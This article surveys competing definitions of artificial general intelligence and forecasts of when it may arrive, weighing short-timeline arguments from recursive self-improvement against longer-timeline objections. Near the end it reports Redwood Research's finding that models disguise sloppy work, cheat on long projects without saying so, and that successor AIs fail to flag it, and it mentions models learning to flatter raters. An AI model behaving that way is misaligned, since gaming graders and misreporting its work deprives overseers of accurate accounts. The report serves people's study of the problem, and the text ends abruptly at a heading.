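# Artificial general intelligence: how soon it may come, and what it is expected to do to mathematics, science and business

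## What counts as AGI, and what a timeline is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that performs at or above human level across most intellectual tasks. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow AI, such as a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated AI milestone will arrive. Published timelines for AGI range from next year to the next century, partly because forecasters disagree about the evidence and partly because they have different milestones in mind.

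A small group of researchers rallied around the term AGI in the 1990s, when interest in AI was low and most of the field thought talk of thinking machines was cranky, according to Musser (2026) in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Musser distinguishes how many kinds of task a system can handle from how well it handles them, a distinction that later usage has blurred. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow range of tasks, while the first large language models could handle many kinds but did so clumsily. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived years ago with those models, because they were general.

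Others date AGI's arrival to September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that the field has no generally accepted test for AGI.

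### How developers make current systems

A large language model runs on a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers have the network predict each next word in a vast body of text. After each prediction, they adjust the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. Predicting the next word in a chemistry textbook well depends on some knowledge of chemistry, so the network learns facts and patterns of reasoning along with grammar.

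The model next goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a person or a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure shifts the weights towards whatever earned high scores. This method suits mathematics and programming well because a computer can often check the answer. Companies began to scale it up heavily in 2024, according to the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

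Developers can also use more computing power when a trained model is answering, so that it reasons at length, tries several approaches and checks them before it replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this technique as widespread among developers, and reports substantial progress on agents. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. It issues a command, such as running a program or opening a web page, reads the result, and chooses its next step. Its weights normally stay fixed while it works. It can keep notes and reread them, but it does not build up skill over months, as a new employee does, unless the developers train it again. Several definitions of AGI depend on whether a system can learn in this way.

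More computing power, or compute, allows a bigger network, more text and more practice, and performance has improved with scale in a fairly regular way. Better algorithms give the same performance with less compute. Forecasters often multiply the two gains and call the result effective compute. If a company trains with ten times the compute, and its new methods need only a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold. The AI Futures Project acknowledges in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that this measure depends on the yardstick chosen for "the same result", and that it is increasingly doubtful that a single figure for training compute determines how capable a model is.

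AI researchers credit several inputs for the field's progress. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked respondents to imagine the past decade with half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have hurt progress most and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have hurt it least, though every input mattered a good deal.

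### The competing definitions

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, note that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. One could count by wages, hours or number of tasks, and include or exclude work such as plumbing and nursing. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses an even looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans".

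Surveys need a more precise definition. Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They excluded tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". They asked different respondents about full automation of labour, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median forecasts were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, although the two milestones should be close together because occupations consist of tasks.

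Grace and colleagues do not know why two near-synonyms produced dates about seventy years apart. The second group first had to think through particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have pictured physical work or actual adoption, despite the instruction. The gap suggests that many respondents were not using the definition as written, which is a reason to treat both dates with caution.

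The abbreviation HLMI can mislead because surveys define it differently. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is a far lower standard than the newer survey's, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues at one point attach the older wording to the newer survey's dates.

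The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls a standing panel of experts and skilled forecasters, has the most detailed definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The human standard is fixed at its 2025 level, so professionals who get better with AI's help do not raise it. The panel forecasts when more than half its members will agree that such a system exists, which could be somewhat later than when it first exists, since people take time to be persuaded.

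The AI Futures Project has mostly given up on the word AGI and forecasts a ladder of milestones:

- **Automated Coder (AC).** An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts it.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. This wording is from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.
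- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** The AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. When the group's recent charts show a date for "AGI", this is the milestone they mean.
- **Superintelligence.** The AI is much better than the best people at virtually all such tasks. The group's rule of thumb is a lead over the best human twice as large as the best human's lead over the median professional.

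The first two are less demanding than they sound. Each compares AI working without people to people working without AI, so human engineers could still be adding something useful when an Automated Coder arrives. The step from AC to SAR depends on research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. The AI Futures Project's model also includes a more exact test for TED-AI, which is whether the system could automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

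All of these compare AI with people at work. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare it with a person's mental abilities instead. Their AGI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they borrow their categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built up from a century of test results. It gives ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score:

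| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

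Both models are old by now, and their scores are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026, but the shape of the profile is still useful. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none for memory storage would score 90%, yet it could not retain what it learned from one day to the next. It would fail this standard, which, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) stresses, requires parity across the whole profile. The same paper finds that the definition does not settle whether performance that depends on prompting should count. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and warn that their score does not directly predict automation. Their target is a human-level mind, which might or might not be able to run an economy.

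### A worked example

Suppose a system proves hard theorems and writes most of a firm's code, but cannot run a laboratory or learn a job over several months.

| Definition | Does it qualify? | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Generality at any level (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes | It takes on open-ended requests |
| Automated Coder | Perhaps | Whether the firm would sooner lose its engineers than the AI |
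| Superhuman AI Researcher | Not shown | Research taste, which proofs and code do not establish |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not | How one counts "most" work, and whether physical work is in |
| TED-AI | Probably not | Whether three months of preparation can stand in for learning on the job |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Very likely not | Any one desk occupation that depends on slowly acquired knowledge |
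| HLMI, full automation of labour | No | The laboratory alone is enough to fail it |
| Full score from Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Long-term memory storage |

The common boast that "AI writes most of our code" does not show that an AI meets the Automated Coder test in the table. A firm would keep its engineers if their remaining work were deciding what to build and remembering why the old system works as it does, but it might not if that work were routine checking.

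The inability to learn a job matters under nearly every definition of AGI, though how much is disputed, while laboratory work matters only under definitions that include physical work. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project considers the lack of continual learning one of the two most plausible limits of current methods, but he also thinks that large stores of notes and frequent retraining might make up for it.

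In real cases, unlike in the example, the abilities may belong to different systems. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, an unreleased internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. AGI Society therefore does not credit Astra with the internal model's work when it judges whether Astra is AGI.

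### How to read a forecast

A forecast may concern any of three stages, which Sarma and colleagues call capability, deployment and societal transformation. A capability exists once some system has it, perhaps only inside the company that built it. Deployment means the capability is part of widely used products and ways of working. Transformation begins when productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states measurably change. They observe that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

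HLMI and TED-AI belong to the first stage. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is closer to the second, since the system must be on sale at a tolerable price. "Transformative AI", which some older forecasts use to mean AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, belongs to the third. People also disagree about how long the gaps between stages will last. American factories took two to four decades to show broad productivity gains from electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

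The single year in a headline is usually a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A median doesn't show how wide the range of plausible dates is. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. Lifland's later forecasts give earlier dates. For someone who has to prepare for an early arrival, the 10% date is more useful than the median.

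The form of the question also affects the answer. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents when the chance of HLMI having arrived would reach a given probability, and the other half how likely it was to arrive by a given year. The first group's median was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Neither form is known to be more accurate, so the published figure gives both equal weight.

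People also tend to leave out a forecast's conditions when they repeat it. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. But the median expert gives an 80% chance that it arrives before 2100 at all, so the overall chances are roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough, because medians of separate questions do not combine exactly, but it is most of a decade later than 2050. The panel's superforecasters gave similar answers. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned that title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

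Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the authors had not made this clear before, and that some of them had been assuming it while their published notes implied otherwise, so comparisons with their older dates need some care. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post urged the industry to pause. If companies did pause and 2027 ended without such a system, the forecast would not have been wrong.

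## The case that AGI is a few years away

Most people who expect AGI within a few years do not expect developers to teach AI one profession after another. They expect AI to become very good at AI research first, and they expect the burst of progress that follows to deal with the rest. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sets out this reasoning in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), and the forecasters of the AI Futures Project share most of it. In outline:

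1. AI is improving very fast at well-specified work, where someone can state the goal in advance and check the result cheaply.
2. AI research consists largely of such work.
3. AI will therefore soon do AI research as well as the best human researchers.
4. Research will then speed up so much that several years of progress fit into one.
5. That progress will remove most of the weaknesses AI still has in other kinds of work.

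The first premise has strong support. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) at which the model succeeds half the time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) estimates that the horizon on easily checked software tasks is about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. The author had expected it to be about four times longer. But on randomly chosen tasks from inside AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's. The horizon is therefore roughly 40 to 60 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on everyday work at an AI company. This counts against the second premise, at least as a description of the job people do there now.

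A test of research taste further supports the second and third premises. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with human experts on eight open-ended problems from AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so a model's programming skill did not affect its score. A researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the computing power counts as having twice the taste. On that scale, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 times the best expert, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems. Sherburn chose the problems, so the result does not show whether a model can tell which problems are worth a company's time.

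The argument depends most on its fifth premise. Without it, the argument leads only to an AI that is superb at AI research, which would not meet most definitions of AGI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines usually dispute this step because they think progress in other fields will have to wait for data from those fields. Even strong evidence that AI research is speeding up does not settle that dispute.

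Patel defends the step by comparing GPT-6 with GPT-3. In Patel's view, GPT-6 is still narrow because it can solve a famous mathematical problem but cannot do a video editor's job. Yet it does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did. Patel argues that if automated research produced that much improvement in a single year, the resulting systems would be general in the way people are. The comparison shows that AI tends to improve at most tasks together, but not that research alone produced the improvement, since companies also gathered data and built practice tasks during those years.

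### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The best-known version of the short-timeline view is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a story that describes, month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain might automate its own research and reach superintelligence. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

The *AI 2027* team thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI to arrive. Their median estimates were later because their forecasts had a long tail of late dates, but many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already slipped from 2027 to 2028 before publication, and others on the team had medians as late as the early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by co-author Scott Alexander, suggests treating the story as an "80th percentile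 fast scenario", meaning there is roughly a one in five chance that events move at least that quickly.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project forecast later dates after rebuilding its model. The new model first extends the trend in METR's time horizons until AI can do all of a company's coding, then estimates how long AI needs to match the best human research taste, and finally simulates AI improving itself. With Eli Lifland's median settings, the forecast date for a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

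About two of those five years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. The old model had neglected diminishing returns (discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones), and a bug had inflated the early speedups. Three other changes added about a year each: expecting slower growth in computing power and staff, counting the computing power that experiments need, and updating estimates of other quantities, mainly how time horizons grow. Corrections to the model thus mattered more than any news about AI. After these changes, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was mid-2032.

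By April 2026 the AI Futures Project had brought those medians forward to mid-2028 and mid-2030. METR had revised its measurements, and new models had kept to the faster trend of recent years. Kokotajlo now assumed that time horizons double every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5, down from 5.5 for both. Kokotajlo had also thought an Automated Coder would need 80% reliability on tasks that take a person three years, but the quality of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded him to lower the task length to one year.

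The team also compared events with its own story. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the stretch from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, without allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

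In August 2026 the medians moved again, to November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster on the team, gave January 2029. The larger change was that the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other ways of estimating the date, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have.

One forecast uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put it at 2, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The starting value is uncertain. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing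 to take part. Anthropic's staff had put their own uplift at 4. The same calculation gives May 2029 if the starting value is 1.2 and September 2027 if it is 4.

The other method uses revenue. In December the team had simply extrapolated the sales of the leading AI companies, then about $20 billion a year and growing fourfold annually, until they reached $100 trillion, most of the world's output, around the end of 2031. In August it tied the leading developer's revenue to the capability of its models and guessed how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in. The team was surprised that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured the answers they already believed.

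### The forecast of November 2026

Three months later the team made its sharpest revision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had concluded that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, although Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI was multiplying the overall pace of progress by 1.7. Until then Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029 at 50%. Now all of them thought one would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028.

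They reached the SAR date by several routes:

| Method | How it works | Date for SAR | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line until AI matches the best human taste | July or September 2027 | Leaves out any further speedup from automation |
| Labour uplift | Extends the growth in how much staff say AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 | Staff may exaggerate; steady exponential growth may be too cautious |
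| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out, and how independently | Late 2027 | Leaves out any further speedup from automation |
| Uplift per point of capability | Extends the growth in the extra speedup that each point on a general capability index brings | July or December 2027 | The date depends on whether one trusts the staff's reports |
| Toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Simulates AI research feeding on itself | Some time in 2027 | Assumes that better software alone can sustain the loop |
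| Full model, filtered | Keeps only the simulations that match METR's findings | February 2027 | Relies on a model that had just missed |

Revenue is missing from the table because the team used it to date the Automated Coder, not SAR.

The filtered model gives the earliest date and deserves the most suspicion. The team runs many simulations with different settings, keeps only those in which AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, and takes the date from them. When it also requires a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moves later, because the remaining simulations show slower growth. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, fewer than one simulation in 25 had a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. With so few matches, the simulations that did match may have done so for the wrong reasons. The simpler methods avoid this problem, though several of them rely on data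 from a single company.

Lifland and colleagues have looked for the cause of the miss without reaching a firm conclusion. Their August uplift figure of 2 would have grown to only about 2.5 by November at the rate Kokotajlo assumed. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must make researchers about ten times faster to double overall progress, because progress depends on more than labour. Coding is only part of research, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap this wide suggests that the model's starting point was far too low or that METR's estimate is too high. If METR is right, the December 2025 revision had reduced the early effects of automation too much.

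Not all sympathetic readers accept the team's 2027 date. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the shift towards earlier dates is correct, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo still expects faster progress. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave better than even odds of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029, and expected superintelligence in 2027.

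### From mathematics to AI research

Patel came to the short-timeline view late. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In three years, AI had gone from struggling with four-digit sums to solving the Navier–Stokes problem.

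Sceptics answer that proving theorems is only part of mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but argues that it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, so they value a new concept more than a long list of settled conjectures. An AI company can use a recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter even if it doesn't know why the recipe works. An AI that works through thousands of well-defined questions and connects ideas from neighbouring fields would therefore be more valuable to an AI company than to a mathematics department.

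Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Its attention mechanism lets the network draw directly on any other word in a passage instead of passing information from word to word. Many researchers had already seen that attention could carry information across long texts and let computers do more of the training in parallel. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, the field lacked persistence and the ability to connect existing ideas, and current AI has plenty of both.

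The example benefits from hindsight. A researcher in 2015 could see many promising combinations of ideas and could not have known that this one would succeed. Finding out required training networks, which takes far more computing power than checking a proof. An AI persistent enough to try every combination would also need the computing power to do so.

Another objection is that someone has to decide what "a smarter model" means before an AI can work towards it, whereas a mathematical proof is either right or wrong. One critic, Cindy Wu, wrote that "climbing a metric involves defining it", and that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures an AI cannot game. For instance, a customer-service model scored on customers' ratings may learn to flatter them.

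Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures already exist. In pretraining, developers can check how well a model predicts text kept out of its training data. Other tests would suit any kind of AI, such as how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a system trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel added that better learning methods tend to carry over from one task to others. Researchers built the transformer for translation, but it also works for images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them for many other tasks.

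That leaves the data, which Wu considers the hard part. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. But most of the improvement in the data came from better filtering and from text that AI had generated. Machine-learning researchers can filter data and generate text with AI without being experts in medicine or law, so an AI that could replace those researchers could do this work too.

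The reply works well for pretraining, where the measure is clear and most of the data is text that already exists. It is weaker for the skills that the fifth premise has to cover, such as running a project for a year, because a reliable score comes late and few written records show how people do the job.

### Company leaders and Paul Christiano

The heads of the leading AI companies have long predicted that AGI will come soon. *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, cited Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as all predicting it within five years. In January 2025, Amodei had said that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027, and Altman had described OpenAI's aim as "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". By December 2025, according to the AI Futures Project, the earliest dates from OpenAI and Anthropic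 were 2027 and 2028.

Anthropic was more specific in its autumn 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, writing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra summarises this threshold as AI plausibly causing progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.

Predicting that AGI will come soon helps all these companies attract investors and staff, which is a reason to discount what their leaders say. The discount should perhaps be small, because Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the leaders' forecasts over the previous 18 months only slightly too optimistic.

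Paul Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the chance of superintelligence within a year is about one in three if developers do not slow down. His main reason, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), is that companies are increasingly automating AI development itself, which could rapidly raise both the amount and the quality of the labour that goes into it. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center. He once led OpenAI's work on making AI do what people intend, and later ran safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He recently joined OpenAI's board, but said he was speaking to Patel as a private citizen.

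Christiano's one-in-three estimate is far from a prediction that superintelligence will arrive within the year, and he did not present it as good news. He wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. OpenAI would give up a good deal by following this advice.

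## The case that AGI is a decade or more away

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will yield AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation is 2040. He gave both figures in a November 2026 discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo that Patel hosted.

Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The thirteen-year gap overstates their disagreement, because an AI could surpass every expert well before there were enough chips and robots for it to do everybody's work. Erdil's forecast also puts more weight on the next few years than its median suggests. If an explosion before 2029 would bring full automation well before 2040, his figures assign a probability of about 20% to the next two years and only about 30% to the eleven years after that. One reading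 is that the feedback loop will either take hold soon or turn out to be too weak.

### Why Erdil doubts the feedback loop

Erdil says he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how likely a software intelligence explosion is. Erdil calls this a software-only singularity. In this scenario, a company has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Its AI finds ways to use them more efficiently, the better AI that results finds further ways, and the loop runs long enough to fit something like ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

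Erdil (2025) argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that past progress came from computing power and data as well as ideas. The most important new methods seem to need large experiments to discover, and many work only at large scale. A company with a million automated researchers but no new chips would therefore think of far more experiments than it could run. He also argued that a researcher's job is as messy as other office jobs, so it should not be much easier to automate.

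Erdil called these arguments "not very strong". He thought a software-only explosion was about as likely as not if they failed, and put its overall chance at about 10% over the next decade. Those figures imply roughly a one in five chance that the arguments fail.

No company has automated its research while holding chips and data fixed, the experiment that would settle the matter. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, makes a loop more plausible, but it does not show how far it would go once chips became the limit. Some people who take the loop more seriously give odds fairly close to Erdil's. Redwood Research's post on easily checked software tasks put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%.

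### How the 2025 forecast has aged

In April 2025 Erdil expected AI to take about 20 years to automate all remote work, with a 30% chance that it would take less than ten. He first estimated that people around the world earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do from home. If sales at Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, kept growing exponentially, they would reach that amount in seven or eight years.

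Erdil expected the AI industry's growth to slow. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. He assumed that the AI industry's growth rate would fall by about 30% with each doubling, so the seventh doubling would take more than eight times as long as the first.

The slowdown has not shown up at the leading companies. According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's revenue has been growing at an annualised 8,400%. No company could sustain that rate for long, and one company's growth is not the whole industry's trend, but this growth is the opposite of what Erdil predicted.

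His second reason was the supply of chips needed to run AI. He put the computing power of a human brain at 10^15 operations per second. By that estimate, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 matched about four million brains, in a world of eight billion people. He expected AI to need at least as much computing power as the people it replaced, and thought the supply would overtake all human brains within about 20 years. This argument is relevant to when AI could do all remote work, but much less so to when AI could first match the best experts, because a company needs far fewer chips to run a few hundred thousand automated researchers.

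Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil's co-founder at Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, gave Patel a cruder estimate in 2025. He said AI had gained one major ability about every three years (playing complex games, then using language, then abstract reasoning), and each had taken roughly a thousandfold increase in computing power. He thought computing power could grow perhaps another thousandfold or ten-thousandfold before data centres took up a sizeable share of the world's output. At the old rate, that would add about one more ability, but he named several that might be missing, including autonomy and staying coherent over long tasks.

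The count depends on what qualifies as one ability. Autonomy also came sooner than the count implies, at least in software. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Models now complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day.

Another of Erdil's observations is out of date. He said in 2025 that reasoning models knew more than any person but had never found even a small interesting link between two fields. By November 2026, Patel was crediting AI's search for such links with hundreds of important mathematical results.

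Erdil has moved his forecasts accordingly:

| | 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | All remote work automated around 2045 | Full automation in 2040 |
| Software-only explosion | About 10% over ten years | 10–20% over three years |
| Playing an unfamiliar video game | AI "very far" from it | AI able to beat any game on the Steam store in 2027 |

The middle row shows the largest change. The percentages look alike, but the new one covers less than a third of the time.

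### What tests leave out

Erdil's point about jobs has held up better. Booking flights takes up only a small part of a travel agent's day, even though people think of it as what the agent does. An AI that books flights perfectly would leave most of the job undone. Tests also encourage people to mistake a few tasks for the whole job, because a task has to be compact and easy to score to be included. A person who does well on such tasks usually has the other abilities the job requires, but an AI may not.

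Cotra argues in *Six milestones for AI automation* (April 2026) that if people stopped working in any major sector of the economy, its output would fall to zero, as it always would have. Combine harvesters make farmers vastly more productive than they were in the year 1000, but without farmers the harvesters would stand idle. This is one measure of how far AI still has to go, but it is a poor guide to timing, since output without people could stay at zero until just before AI became able to run a sector alone.

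Erdil and Besiroglu use Moravec's paradox to explain AI's uneven abilities. The paradox is that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. Evolution refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years but had little time to improve algebra, so people are poor at algebra and a machine can overtake them quickly. On this view, AI's advantage should shrink as it moves on to skills that evolved earlier. Erdil estimated in 2025 that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at online research.

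### Learning from few examples and on the job

Each training step changes a network's weights only slightly, so a model usually needs a great many examples to learn a new skill, while people need far fewer. In November 2026 even Patel, who expects AGI soon, named how quickly people master an unfamiliar video game as one of the key ways they differ from current AI.

Kokotajlo agrees that AI uses data inefficiently but expects the problem to "melt away" once automated research speeds up. He may be right, but he assumes the acceleration that Erdil doubts, so his reply cannot settle their dispute.

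Learning over months on a job is a separate problem. An agent's notes can store facts well, but much of what an experienced employee has learned is skill. Erdil illustrated the difference with a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude played Pokémon Red. Claude could probably have told a stuck player how to get through a cave called Mount Moon, yet it got stuck there itself for 48 hours.

That model is old, but the worry remains. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra considered why the world might still lack superintelligence in 2036. He said AI might excel at everything people turn into a test or a practice task, while continual learning stayed unsolved and the skills failed to carry over to real work. Millidge thinks this is unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some skills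 that carry over. In jobs where each employee sees only a few important cases a year, whether Kokotajlo's remedy of frequent retraining would work depends on how well AI can learn from few examples.

### Reliability over long, unscripted work

Small errors add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes will finish a hundred steps without an error only 37% of the time. People also make mistakes, but they catch many of them. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that models still cannot check themselves well enough and that their weakest abilities hold back the rest. A model may write far more code than a person without making that person a hundred times more productive.

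Training can make this worse. If a grader cannot tell careful work from work that merely looks careful, the model earns the same reward for both. As a result, according to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, models often make sloppy or incomplete work look better than it is on large tasks that are hard to check. In very difficult, long projects, they commonly cheat without making that clear. Other AIs that continue the project often fail to flag the cheating, partly because the earlier write-ups convince them.

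More training should help to some extent. Paul Christiano told Patel that better graders and fixes for this kind of cheating will help for the next few generations of models. Nobody has a good test of messy work, so it is hard to say how large the gap between clean and messy work is now. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours reviewed the best attempts at one, which include simulated vending-machine businesses, a group of AIs that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He considers the nature of the gap one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

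### Perception, physical skill and Yann LeCun

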